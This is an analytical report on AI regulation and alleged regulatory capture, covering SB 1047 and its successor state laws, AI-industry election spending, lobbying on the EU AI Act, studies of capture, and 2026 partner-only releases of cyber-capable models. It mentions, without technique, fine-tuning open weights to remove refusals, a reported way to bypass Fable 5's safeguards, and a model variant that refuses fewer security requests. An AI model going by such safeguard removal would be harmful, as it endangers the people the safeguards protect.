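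SB 1047's clause on derivative models treated open-weight and closed developers alike on paper, but it weighed more heavily on open-weight developers. For example, if a company released the weights of a model that cost $150 million, and a stranger spent $50,000 training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, the altered version would still have been a derivative of the company's model. If it then helped somebody attack a power grid, the state could have asked whether the company had taken reasonable care before publishing the weights. A closed developer that sold fine-tuning through an API would have faced the same question, but it could have inspected the customer's training data, tested the result and closed the account.

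People disagree about how much more heavily SB 1047's requirement of reasonable care would have fallen on developers of open-weight models than on other developers, and no court ever interpreted it. Supporters said that reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, so a careless developer could already be sued. Opponents replied that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a model that anyone can modify, and that cautious lawyers would advise against publishing one. Lawrence Lessig, a co-founder of Creative Commons and a long-standing advocate of open licences, backed the bill because he thought safer open models would be more popular with developers. Yann LeCun predicted that it would kill open-source AI.

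### Who supported and opposed it

| Who | Position on SB 1047 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sells closed models |
| Meta | Opposed | Publishes weights and sells advertising |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Opposed | Invest in start-ups, many of which use open weights |
| TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Represent large companies |
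| Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li | Opposed | LeCun worked for Meta, and Ng invested in start-ups |
| Microsoft | Sought amendments | Invested in OpenAI and sells cloud computing |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Sells closed models |
| Elon Musk | Supported | Owned xAI, a frontier developer |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Supported | No obvious one |
| At least 113 current and former AI company employees | Supported | Often paid partly in their employers' shares |
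| Center for AI Safety, Encode and Economic Security California | Sponsored the bill | Non-profit groups |

OpenAI opposed the bill, which is evidence against the view that it was designed to protect closed-model developers. The company argued that Congress should set the rules and that a state law would drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter had not criticised a single provision. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, supported the bill and had co-founded a company that sold AI safety testing. He gave up his stake after opponents pointed out that the bill could bring the company customers.

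In August 2024 Wiener accepted several changes, largely in response to requests from Anthropic:

| Subject | Earlier version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard the developer must meet | Reasonable assurance that the model is safe | Reasonable care |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No perjury penalty |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board within an existing agency |
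| Penalties before any harm | Available to the attorney general | Only for an imminent threat to public safety |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered according to computing power | Covered only if fine-tuning cost over $10 million |

These amendments eased the bill's requirements for every developer, and the last was meant to help start-ups that fine-tune open-weight models. Anthropic clearly influenced the bill, but it did not use that influence to impose costs on smaller rivals. A fairer criticism would be that Anthropic weakened a bill that would have regulated it. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain.

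The legislature passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Both sides cited polls to claim public support, but the results depended heavily on the wording. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and found 28% in favour. A poll for the Center for AI Safety, with a question about testing models for safety risks, found 77% support.

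Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. The sponsors had offered the same exemption for smaller developers as their main answer to the charge that the bill would entrench incumbents.

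### SB 53, RAISE and SB 315

Newsom asked a group of academics, including Fei-Fei Li, for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.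 The revenue test will matter much more by then, because it will determine how many of those developers must meet all the duties.

None of the laws requires a licence, and none makes developers responsible, as SB 1047 would have, for what other people do with a released model. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects "unreleased" weights from theft, which leaves it free to release them. Open-weight developers must publish the same documents as closed-weight developers.

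The exemption also spares the small firms that a fixed compliance cost would hurt most. Illinois requires audits of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not of a start-up with $50 million in revenue. Meta must also be audited, because of its advertising revenue rather than because it has published weights.

The audits were the most disputed part. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Accounts of New York's final law differ. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says it requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, while the law firm Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent to Illinois's yearly audit in either of the other states.

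The two largest American developers of closed models and the trade groups took opposite sides on Illinois's SB 315. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout and that the House passed it 110–0. TechNet, a trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that another trade group, Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked legislators to reject it.

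OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons to accept the law that had little to do with hurting competitors. They already published safety plans, and three similar state laws are easier to follow than fifty different ones. Amendments addressed several concerns, including Anthropic's, by clarifying who could conduct audits and how to protect confidential information. The legislature also delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. The largest penalty is $3 million per violation, or 0.006% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. These concessions give critics of industry influence a stronger argument than the law's effect on competitors does.

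### The exchange between Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. He compared people who insisted AI was just a machine to a child who turns on the light hoping the shape in the bedroom is only a pile of clothes. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

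A week later Amodei answered that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because it sold its models to tens of thousands of them. The exemption is a good answer as far as SB 53 goes, but the argument about customers is weaker, because a company can value start-ups as customers and still prefer that none of them build a competing model.

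Sacks's claim about responsibility doesn't fit the dates. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Anthropic first got involved by asking for a narrower bill. It endorsed SB 53 only in September 2025, shortly before the legislature's final vote. Some state AI laws do burden small firms, but they are a different kind of law. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, regulates AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the act covers firms that use such systems as well as those that build them. Sacks's claim that Anthropic had made itself the most active company in favour of state regulation is better supported.

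In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to try to stop the state AI laws, which the order described as "cumbersome", according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Only Congress could replace these laws with a national rule, so both sides began spending on congressional elections.

### The money behind the 2026 elections

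Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections in the US, provided they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one light national framework in place of state rules. Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and support candidates who favour stricter rules.

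OpenAI and Anthropic were less directly involved than headlines about a fight between them suggested. Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future as an individual, and OpenAI later endorsed the Illinois law. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to the Public First super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using its money on elections, though Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The restriction limits Anthropic's gift less than it seems to, because money that pays a group's other bills frees other donations for campaigning. Federal election law does not require Public First Action to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

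The two networks spent on opposite sides of the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which covers part of Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that groups on the safety side spent $19 million for Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Other counts are lower. Sledge used federal filings and found $21.3 million from the two networks, while NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives $15 million for Bores and $8 million against. The $8 million figure is the same across the reports, so the difference probably comes from which groups each counted on Bores's side.

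Leading the Future was the first of the two networks, though it said that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. Its attacks on Bores helped make him nationally known. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress sees Leading the Future as a response to Anthropic's support for state laws. Bores explained the spending differently, saying, as NOTUS reported, that $100 million is a small investment for donors who might gain trillions.

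Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote, had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and promised to pursue the same AI rules. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was already the favourite. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether $8 million can defeat a candidate, and Leading the Future gained nothing on policy. Such spending may work better as a warning to other legislators, though Lasher's position suggests that it did not deter him.

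After the primaries, the AI groups shifted their spending toward less competitive races. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. NDTV Profit reported that Public First ultimately spent more than $63 million, by its own figures, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, including Wiener, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because many of its candidates had safe seats.

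Some winners turned out to be poor investments for Leading the Future. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. Leading the Future can still get some of what it wants without a majority, because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

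### How well the capture claim fits

Altman's 2023 licensing proposal could have raised rivals' costs, depending on where the threshold was set. SB 1047 would have raised them to some extent because of how it treated modified models, and OpenAI opposed it. The laws that OpenAI and Anthropic have since supported impose costs on those two companies and a few others of similar size.

Anthropic's record is the most consistent with sincere concern, because it has backed requirements that apply to it but not to its smaller rivals. Its position still brings commercial advantages. Anthropic already employs a large safety staff, so it can meet a reporting rule more cheaply than a competitor such as xAI, and a reputation for caution helps it sell software to banks and governments. But these advantages come from costs imposed on other large companies, whereas the usual complaint is that safety laws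 crush start-ups and open-weight developers.

There is better evidence for the kind of capture in which industry blocks or weakens rules. Lobbying preceded the loss of New York's audit requirement, most of the industry opposed SB 1047, and Leading the Future raised its money to replace state laws with lighter national ones. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, critics would also have to show that these changes went against the public interest. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 doesn't establish that on its own, because his argument about small models was at least a reasonable objection.

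### What European privacy law did to competition

A law can concentrate a market without being designed to. The best-known evidence comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and limits how organisations use personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video.

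One week after enforcement began, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration rose by 17%. Johnson and his colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose one vendor has 40% of a market and six others have 10% each. The index is 0.40² + 6 × 0.10² = 0.22. If websites then drop two of the small vendors without replacing them, the large vendor has 50% of the remaining market and the other four have 12.5% each. The index rises to about 0.31, even though the large vendor has gained no customers. Something similar happened after the GDPR, when vendors belonging to Google and Facebook increased their relative share of a shrinking market.

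The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. The study is therefore good evidence that a compliance burden can quickly favour large suppliers, but weaker evidence that the effect lasts.

The comparison with the GDPR applies best to broad rules that reach a supplier's customers. Under the GDPR, a website could be liable for how its vendors handled data, so a cautious manager would keep Google and drop an unknown firm. A law that made every hospital or bank liable for the AI model it used could also favor well-known suppliers. A licensing system might concentrate the market more, since unlicensed developers above the threshold couldn't sell at all. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 resemble the GDPR much less, because they put their main duties on a few large developers and none on ordinary customers.

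Customers could still extend the rules to developers the law does not cover. According to the National Law Review article, the Illinois law is likely to change vendor contracts and the checks that companies make before buying AI. If a bank starts to demand the audit that the law requires of OpenAI, a small developer will either pay for one or lose the sale, and an open-weight model that the bank downloads for free may come with no audit. The Illinois audits begin in January 2028, so researchers still have time to record which models companies use before then and measure what changes, as Johnson and his colleagues did for websites.

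## Lobbying on the EU AI Act and the studies of regulatory capture

The European Union's AI Act began as a law about the uses of AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft banned a few practices and put strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. A company that sells a general-purpose model doesn't know which of these uses its customers plan. Legislators therefore had to decide whether the developer or the customer should carry the duties, and much of the industry's lobbying concerned that choice.

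### OpenAI's white paper

In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (June 2023), Perrigo revealed that OpenAI had worked to weaken the law while publicly calling for stronger rules. His evidence included a seven-page paper the company sent to EU officials in September 2022. Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations* quotes the paper's central claim: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." OpenAI conceded that customers could use the model in high-risk ways, but it wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that deliberately did so. Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for the same arrangement, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023).

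The arrangement would have moved compliance costs from a few large developers to their customers, many of them small. It might also have made AI less safe, since developers can put less effort into safety when the law places the burden on their customers, as in the model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*, OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed considerably since. The paper also came eight months before Altman called for licensing in the US Senate, and he wanted licences only for models far more capable than GPT-3. The two positions therefore don't strictly contradict each other, but OpenAI did resist the binding rule that European legislators were drafting. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply, though he took this back within days.

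That June, the European Parliament adopted a version of the bill that didn't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves and gave developers of "foundation models" a lighter set of duties. OpenAI had encouraged legislators to create that category, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concluded that the company's lobbying had succeeded. That may be right, but the conclusion rests only on the outcome. Legislators had their own reason to avoid the high-risk label, because it would have applied the same duties to a model whether people used it to write poems or to rank job applicants.

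### Mistral and the three governments

Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023 and published the weights of its first model that September. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was one of the company's early advisers and shareholders. Two experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) independently brought up his case. He had criticised the technology industry while in office, then lobbied at Mistral for a provision that would exempt the company.

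By October 2023 negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments were close to agreeing on binding rules for foundation models, with extra duties for the most powerful. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed these rules and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models, which was close to what OpenAI had asked for a year earlier.

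Mistral had a motive to influence French policy and, through its adviser, access to the government, but it is harder to say how much it changed that policy. The French government wanted a national AI champion whether or not one of its former ministers owned shares in it, and Germany had a developer of its own, Aleph Alpha. Under the definition of capture that requires industry to have caused the result, a government that sincerely wants to protect a local company is hard to classify, because the company may get what it wants without persuading anyone.

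The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The December 2023 deal kept binding rules, backed by penalties, for every general-purpose model and reserved the heaviest duties for the largest. A few days later, President Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

### What the Act asks of open models

The Act calls a model open-source if its licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and if the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. Developers of these models are exempt from some duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to do harm on a large scale.

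| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

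The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add smaller models to the list. For a standard language model, a common estimate of the computing needed is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Meta trained its largest Llama model of 2024, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold, so openness does not spare it the full set of duties. A model with 7 billion parameters, the size of Mistral's first, would cross the line only after about 238 trillion tokens, some 15 times as much text as Meta used. The threshold therefore left the start-up's early models well clear. One of Wei's interviewees cited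 attempts to raise such thresholds, and to stretch the definition of open source, as examples of how companies tried to weaken the Act.

*Anti-Regulatory AI*, by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, warns that Meta's practice of calling Llama "open source" could help the company qualify for lighter regulation without the transparency that the term used to imply. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines largely prevent this by excluding licences that forbid commercial use or require the biggest users to seek permission. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

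A developer of open weights sought lighter rules, as the leading closed developers had. The exemption therefore complicates the usual story, in which closed developers seek strict rules to hurt open ones. If it frees Mistral from a duty that a small closed competitor has to meet, it makes that competitor's product relatively more expensive. In practice the advantage is modest, because the exemption mostly spares Mistral paperwork.

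In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral released its best model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the Parliament felt misled, since Mistral's supporters had presented the company as Europe's open alternative to American companies. The timing is embarrassing, but it doesn't prove that Mistral's support for open models was insincere, because the company may have needed money.

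### The code of practice and the delay

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Independent experts, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, had drafted a code of practice to explain how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral and Meta, the best-known Western developers of open weights, made opposite choices, so whether a company published its weights doesn't predict whether it signed. But a week before Mistral agreed to sign, it had joined more than 40 European companies in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act's main duties.

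*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Act's code of practice became weaker with each draft until its protections for human rights were optional. The final version requires developers of the largest models to assess four specific dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, although the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. This is one of the better examples of catastrophic risks displacing other harms in a rule. Deciding whether companies caused this would require comparing the successive drafts with what each company asked for.

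In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before many of those duties would have begun. They now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law also added a ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

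Companies had lobbied for a delay and got one. The delay also had a practical reason, because the technical standards that would tell businesses how to comply were late. One expert in Wei's study suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the standards bodies down, which would make industry partly responsible for the late standards too, but no other interviewee mentioned this.

Governments may also loosen rules because they fear falling behind other countries. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety oversight and winning the AI race, which he thinks is badly wrong. If he is right, officials can pass a bad deregulatory law because of their own mistaken strategy, and lobbyists who repeat the argument may be telling them what they already think.

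### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues carried out their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to two current or former congressional staff members, five academics and researchers, and ten people from think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. (One interview was with a group, so the number of people was slightly higher.) The interviewees discussed a list of ways in which companies influence American AI policy. These came up most often:

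| Form of influence | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, dinners and events with officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
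| Media capture | Sponsoring content and events at news outlets | 7 |

One interviewee pointed out that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. Another, a former congressional staff member, said companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where officials are bound to lose because the companies know the statistics far better. The former staff member also said companies can support people who already agree with them, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. A study of funding would have great difficulty detecting this kind of influence.

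High counts partly reflect people recognising an item on a list, because Wei showed the interviewees a table of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, which excluded company advocates but also the people who know most about the lobbying. RAND funded the work through gifts from its supporters, and RAND's head had called for AI licensing. The researchers deliberately left out ways in which industry influence might benefit the public.

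Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They also disagreed about what the policy should achieve. They named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. Without some agreement on the goal, it is hard to say that a rule has departed from it.

### Adding rules and removing them

Only three of the 17 interviews mentioned companies using AI policy to gain an advantage over competitors. One expert thought that barriers to entry made little difference when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Another thought developers had yet to turn their models into successful businesses, which was more plausible in early 2024 than it is now. The experts worried mainly about weak rules or none, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

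Regulatory capture that removes a duty can benefit everyone in the industry at once, so a trade association can campaign for it without upsetting its members. A licence that keeps newcomers out divides the industry, because the companies that have one gain at the expense of those that don't. One congressional staff member told Wei that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes a similar complaint about the industry's campaign against California's SB 1047.

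The evidence needed is also different. An economist can judge a licence by reading the clause and estimating what it costs each company. When lobbyists get a duty deleted, critics have to find the earlier draft, show that the lobbying caused the deletion, and argue that the duty would have done more good than harm.

### 249 instances in 100 articles

To map these methods on a larger scale, Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, revolving doors, bribery, ethics washing and disregard for existing laws. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles.

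The team drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 reports collected by researchers who had met weekly for ten months to discuss capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search for Reuters stories published around the negotiations on the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. That search returned 24,629 results, which the team narrowed by source, keywords and a manual check of the titles before sampling.

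The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the Reuters group, and revolving doors in 24% and 5%. Every article in the first group involved capture, because the researchers had collected them as examples of it. Birhane and colleagues obscure this difference in a summary on their website, which describes all 100 articles as coming from around the four events. The 75 Reuters stories are much better evidence about ordinary news coverage, and the team still found at least one mechanism in 64 of them.

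Two people coded each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, overlapped in part on 44 and agreed on nothing in the other 35. They then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus, which corrected simple oversights. But another pair might not have reached the same one, and the low initial agreement suggests that the categories leave a lot to judgement.

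The categories also define capture too broadly. A company that breaches copyright or privacy law counts under "elusion of law", the most common category apart from those about public argument. Breaking a law is different from controlling it, though repeated failure to enforce the law might be a sign of capture. The coding of arguments has a similar problem. "Regulation stifles innovation" was the most frequent narrative, appearing in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Companies do use these arguments to escape rules that the public needs, but independent economists also make them, sometimes correctly, and the coding does not test whether the claim was true of the rule in question.

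Even with perfect coding, the study would count attempts at influence, whether or not they succeeded. If companies lobbied against ten bills, a newspaper could report ten instances of lobbying whether the bills all passed or all failed. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effect each mechanism has. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore goes further than the count supports. The list of mechanisms is still useful because investigators can use it to decide where to look.

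### Safety techniques as arguments

Some influence on regulation comes from the technology itself. *Anti-Regulatory AI* takes its distinction between avoiding a law and changing it from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing networks designed to make copyright law harder to enforce.

In its response to the first draft of the AI Act, Google recommended techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' own devices. It then pointed out that a developer using them could not easily meet the draft's requirement to show regulators the training data. Google also asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the law, arguing that it was critical to innovation.

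Yew and Judge write that the EU granted the open-source exemption, but Google got less than it asked for. The final text covers open-source systems if they serve a high-risk or banned use, or if the Act requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. It contains no explicit exemption for the privacy techniques. Hugging Face, Creative Commons and the non-profit research group EleutherAI also asked for protection for open-source developers.

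Yew and Judge find that the industry's argument about safety testing was more effective. In 2023 OpenAI described methods for evaluating dangerous abilities as "nascent" and urged governments to concentrate on improving them. A year later Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited the same immaturity as a reason not to write detailed requirements into SB 1047 too early. Meanwhile both companies were basing their own voluntary safety policies on these evaluations. Such policies can remove the demand for a law. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to leave an approaching fire without fuel.

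Yet the tests were immature, as the correlation between many safety benchmarks and general capability shows. Writing one of those benchmarks into a statute in 2023 would probably have been a mistake. The argument becomes suspect when a company presents its tests as good enough to justify releasing a model but too unreliable to support any legal duty. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people. This kind of influence is difficult to object to because a technique can work well and still help a company avoid a law.

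### Who brings evidence to American agencies

One fear about AI regulation is that companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments on proposed rules and requests for information from US federal agencies. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 such notices about AI and kept 2,664 after removing very short submissions and copies from mass campaigns.

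The researchers used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. About 42% of all research citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between the groups.

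More than half of the 779 organisations and other commenters in that analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Only ten of the 38 were businesses, while 13 were civil society groups. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory that companies use superior information to capture agencies.

That conclusion is reasonable for formal citations, but a company's most valuable information may not have a citation. If a developer tells an agency how much a test costs or how often its filters fail, the figure may come from internal records that no outsider can see. That figure could determine the rule without adding to the company's citation count. Counting companies separately from their trade associations also makes industry look less active than it is, since the associations cited legal sources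 at more than three times the companies' rate.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who keep a range of policy options open, because the groups cite many kinds of source. But the study did not record which policies each comment supported, and a campaign group can cite 50 papers that it chose because they all support the same policy.

The comments also can't show whose requests succeeded, because many of the notices have not led to a rule. The research on other subjects that Tran and colleagues review is mixed. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But in an analysis of 854 federal rules, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their requests, and Love thinks they did so partly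 to protect themselves in court.

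## Limited releases and calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each voluntarily kept their strongest hacking tools from the public and chose which organisations could use them. Both companies also paused some training, and Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down. These decisions were responsible if the dangers are as serious as the companies say, but the limited releases also gave some firms tools that their competitors couldn't buy.

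### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners. Willison (2026) reported on his blog that the company claimed the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* mentions a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

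Anthropic said it chose partners responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. The partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations could join if they met its conditions. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

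Outsiders can check part of this, because a program's maintainers can confirm a reported flaw. METR tested the model in March and estimated that it had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. That supports the claim that the model was unusually capable, but it doesn't show how well the model could break into a defended network.

The choice of partners suited the stated purpose, since a flaw in Windows or in Amazon's servers affects many people. It also suited Anthropic's business, because Amazon and Google have invested in the company and supply it with computing power. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so smaller security firms without access had to compete with them using weaker tools. Any gain in market power was therefore more likely in cybersecurity than in AI models, especially as Google and Microsoft, which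 sell their own models, were also partners.

Sam Altman dismissed the restrictions as "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald (2026). On 7 May OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its own model that refused fewer security requests, to a small group of vetted teams. Dataconomy (2026) described Anthropic's approach as more limited, but Altman's complaint carried less weight now that both companies were choosing which defenders got access.

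### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and reserved the more powerful Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Amodei then published an essay asking for mandatory tests of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Two days later, the government blocked Anthropic's models.

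On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

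The law firm Greenberg Traurig said officials were worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Outsiders had no test results to check these conflicting accounts against.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison reposted. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that Mythos 5 returned for a set of American organisations after the government approved it.

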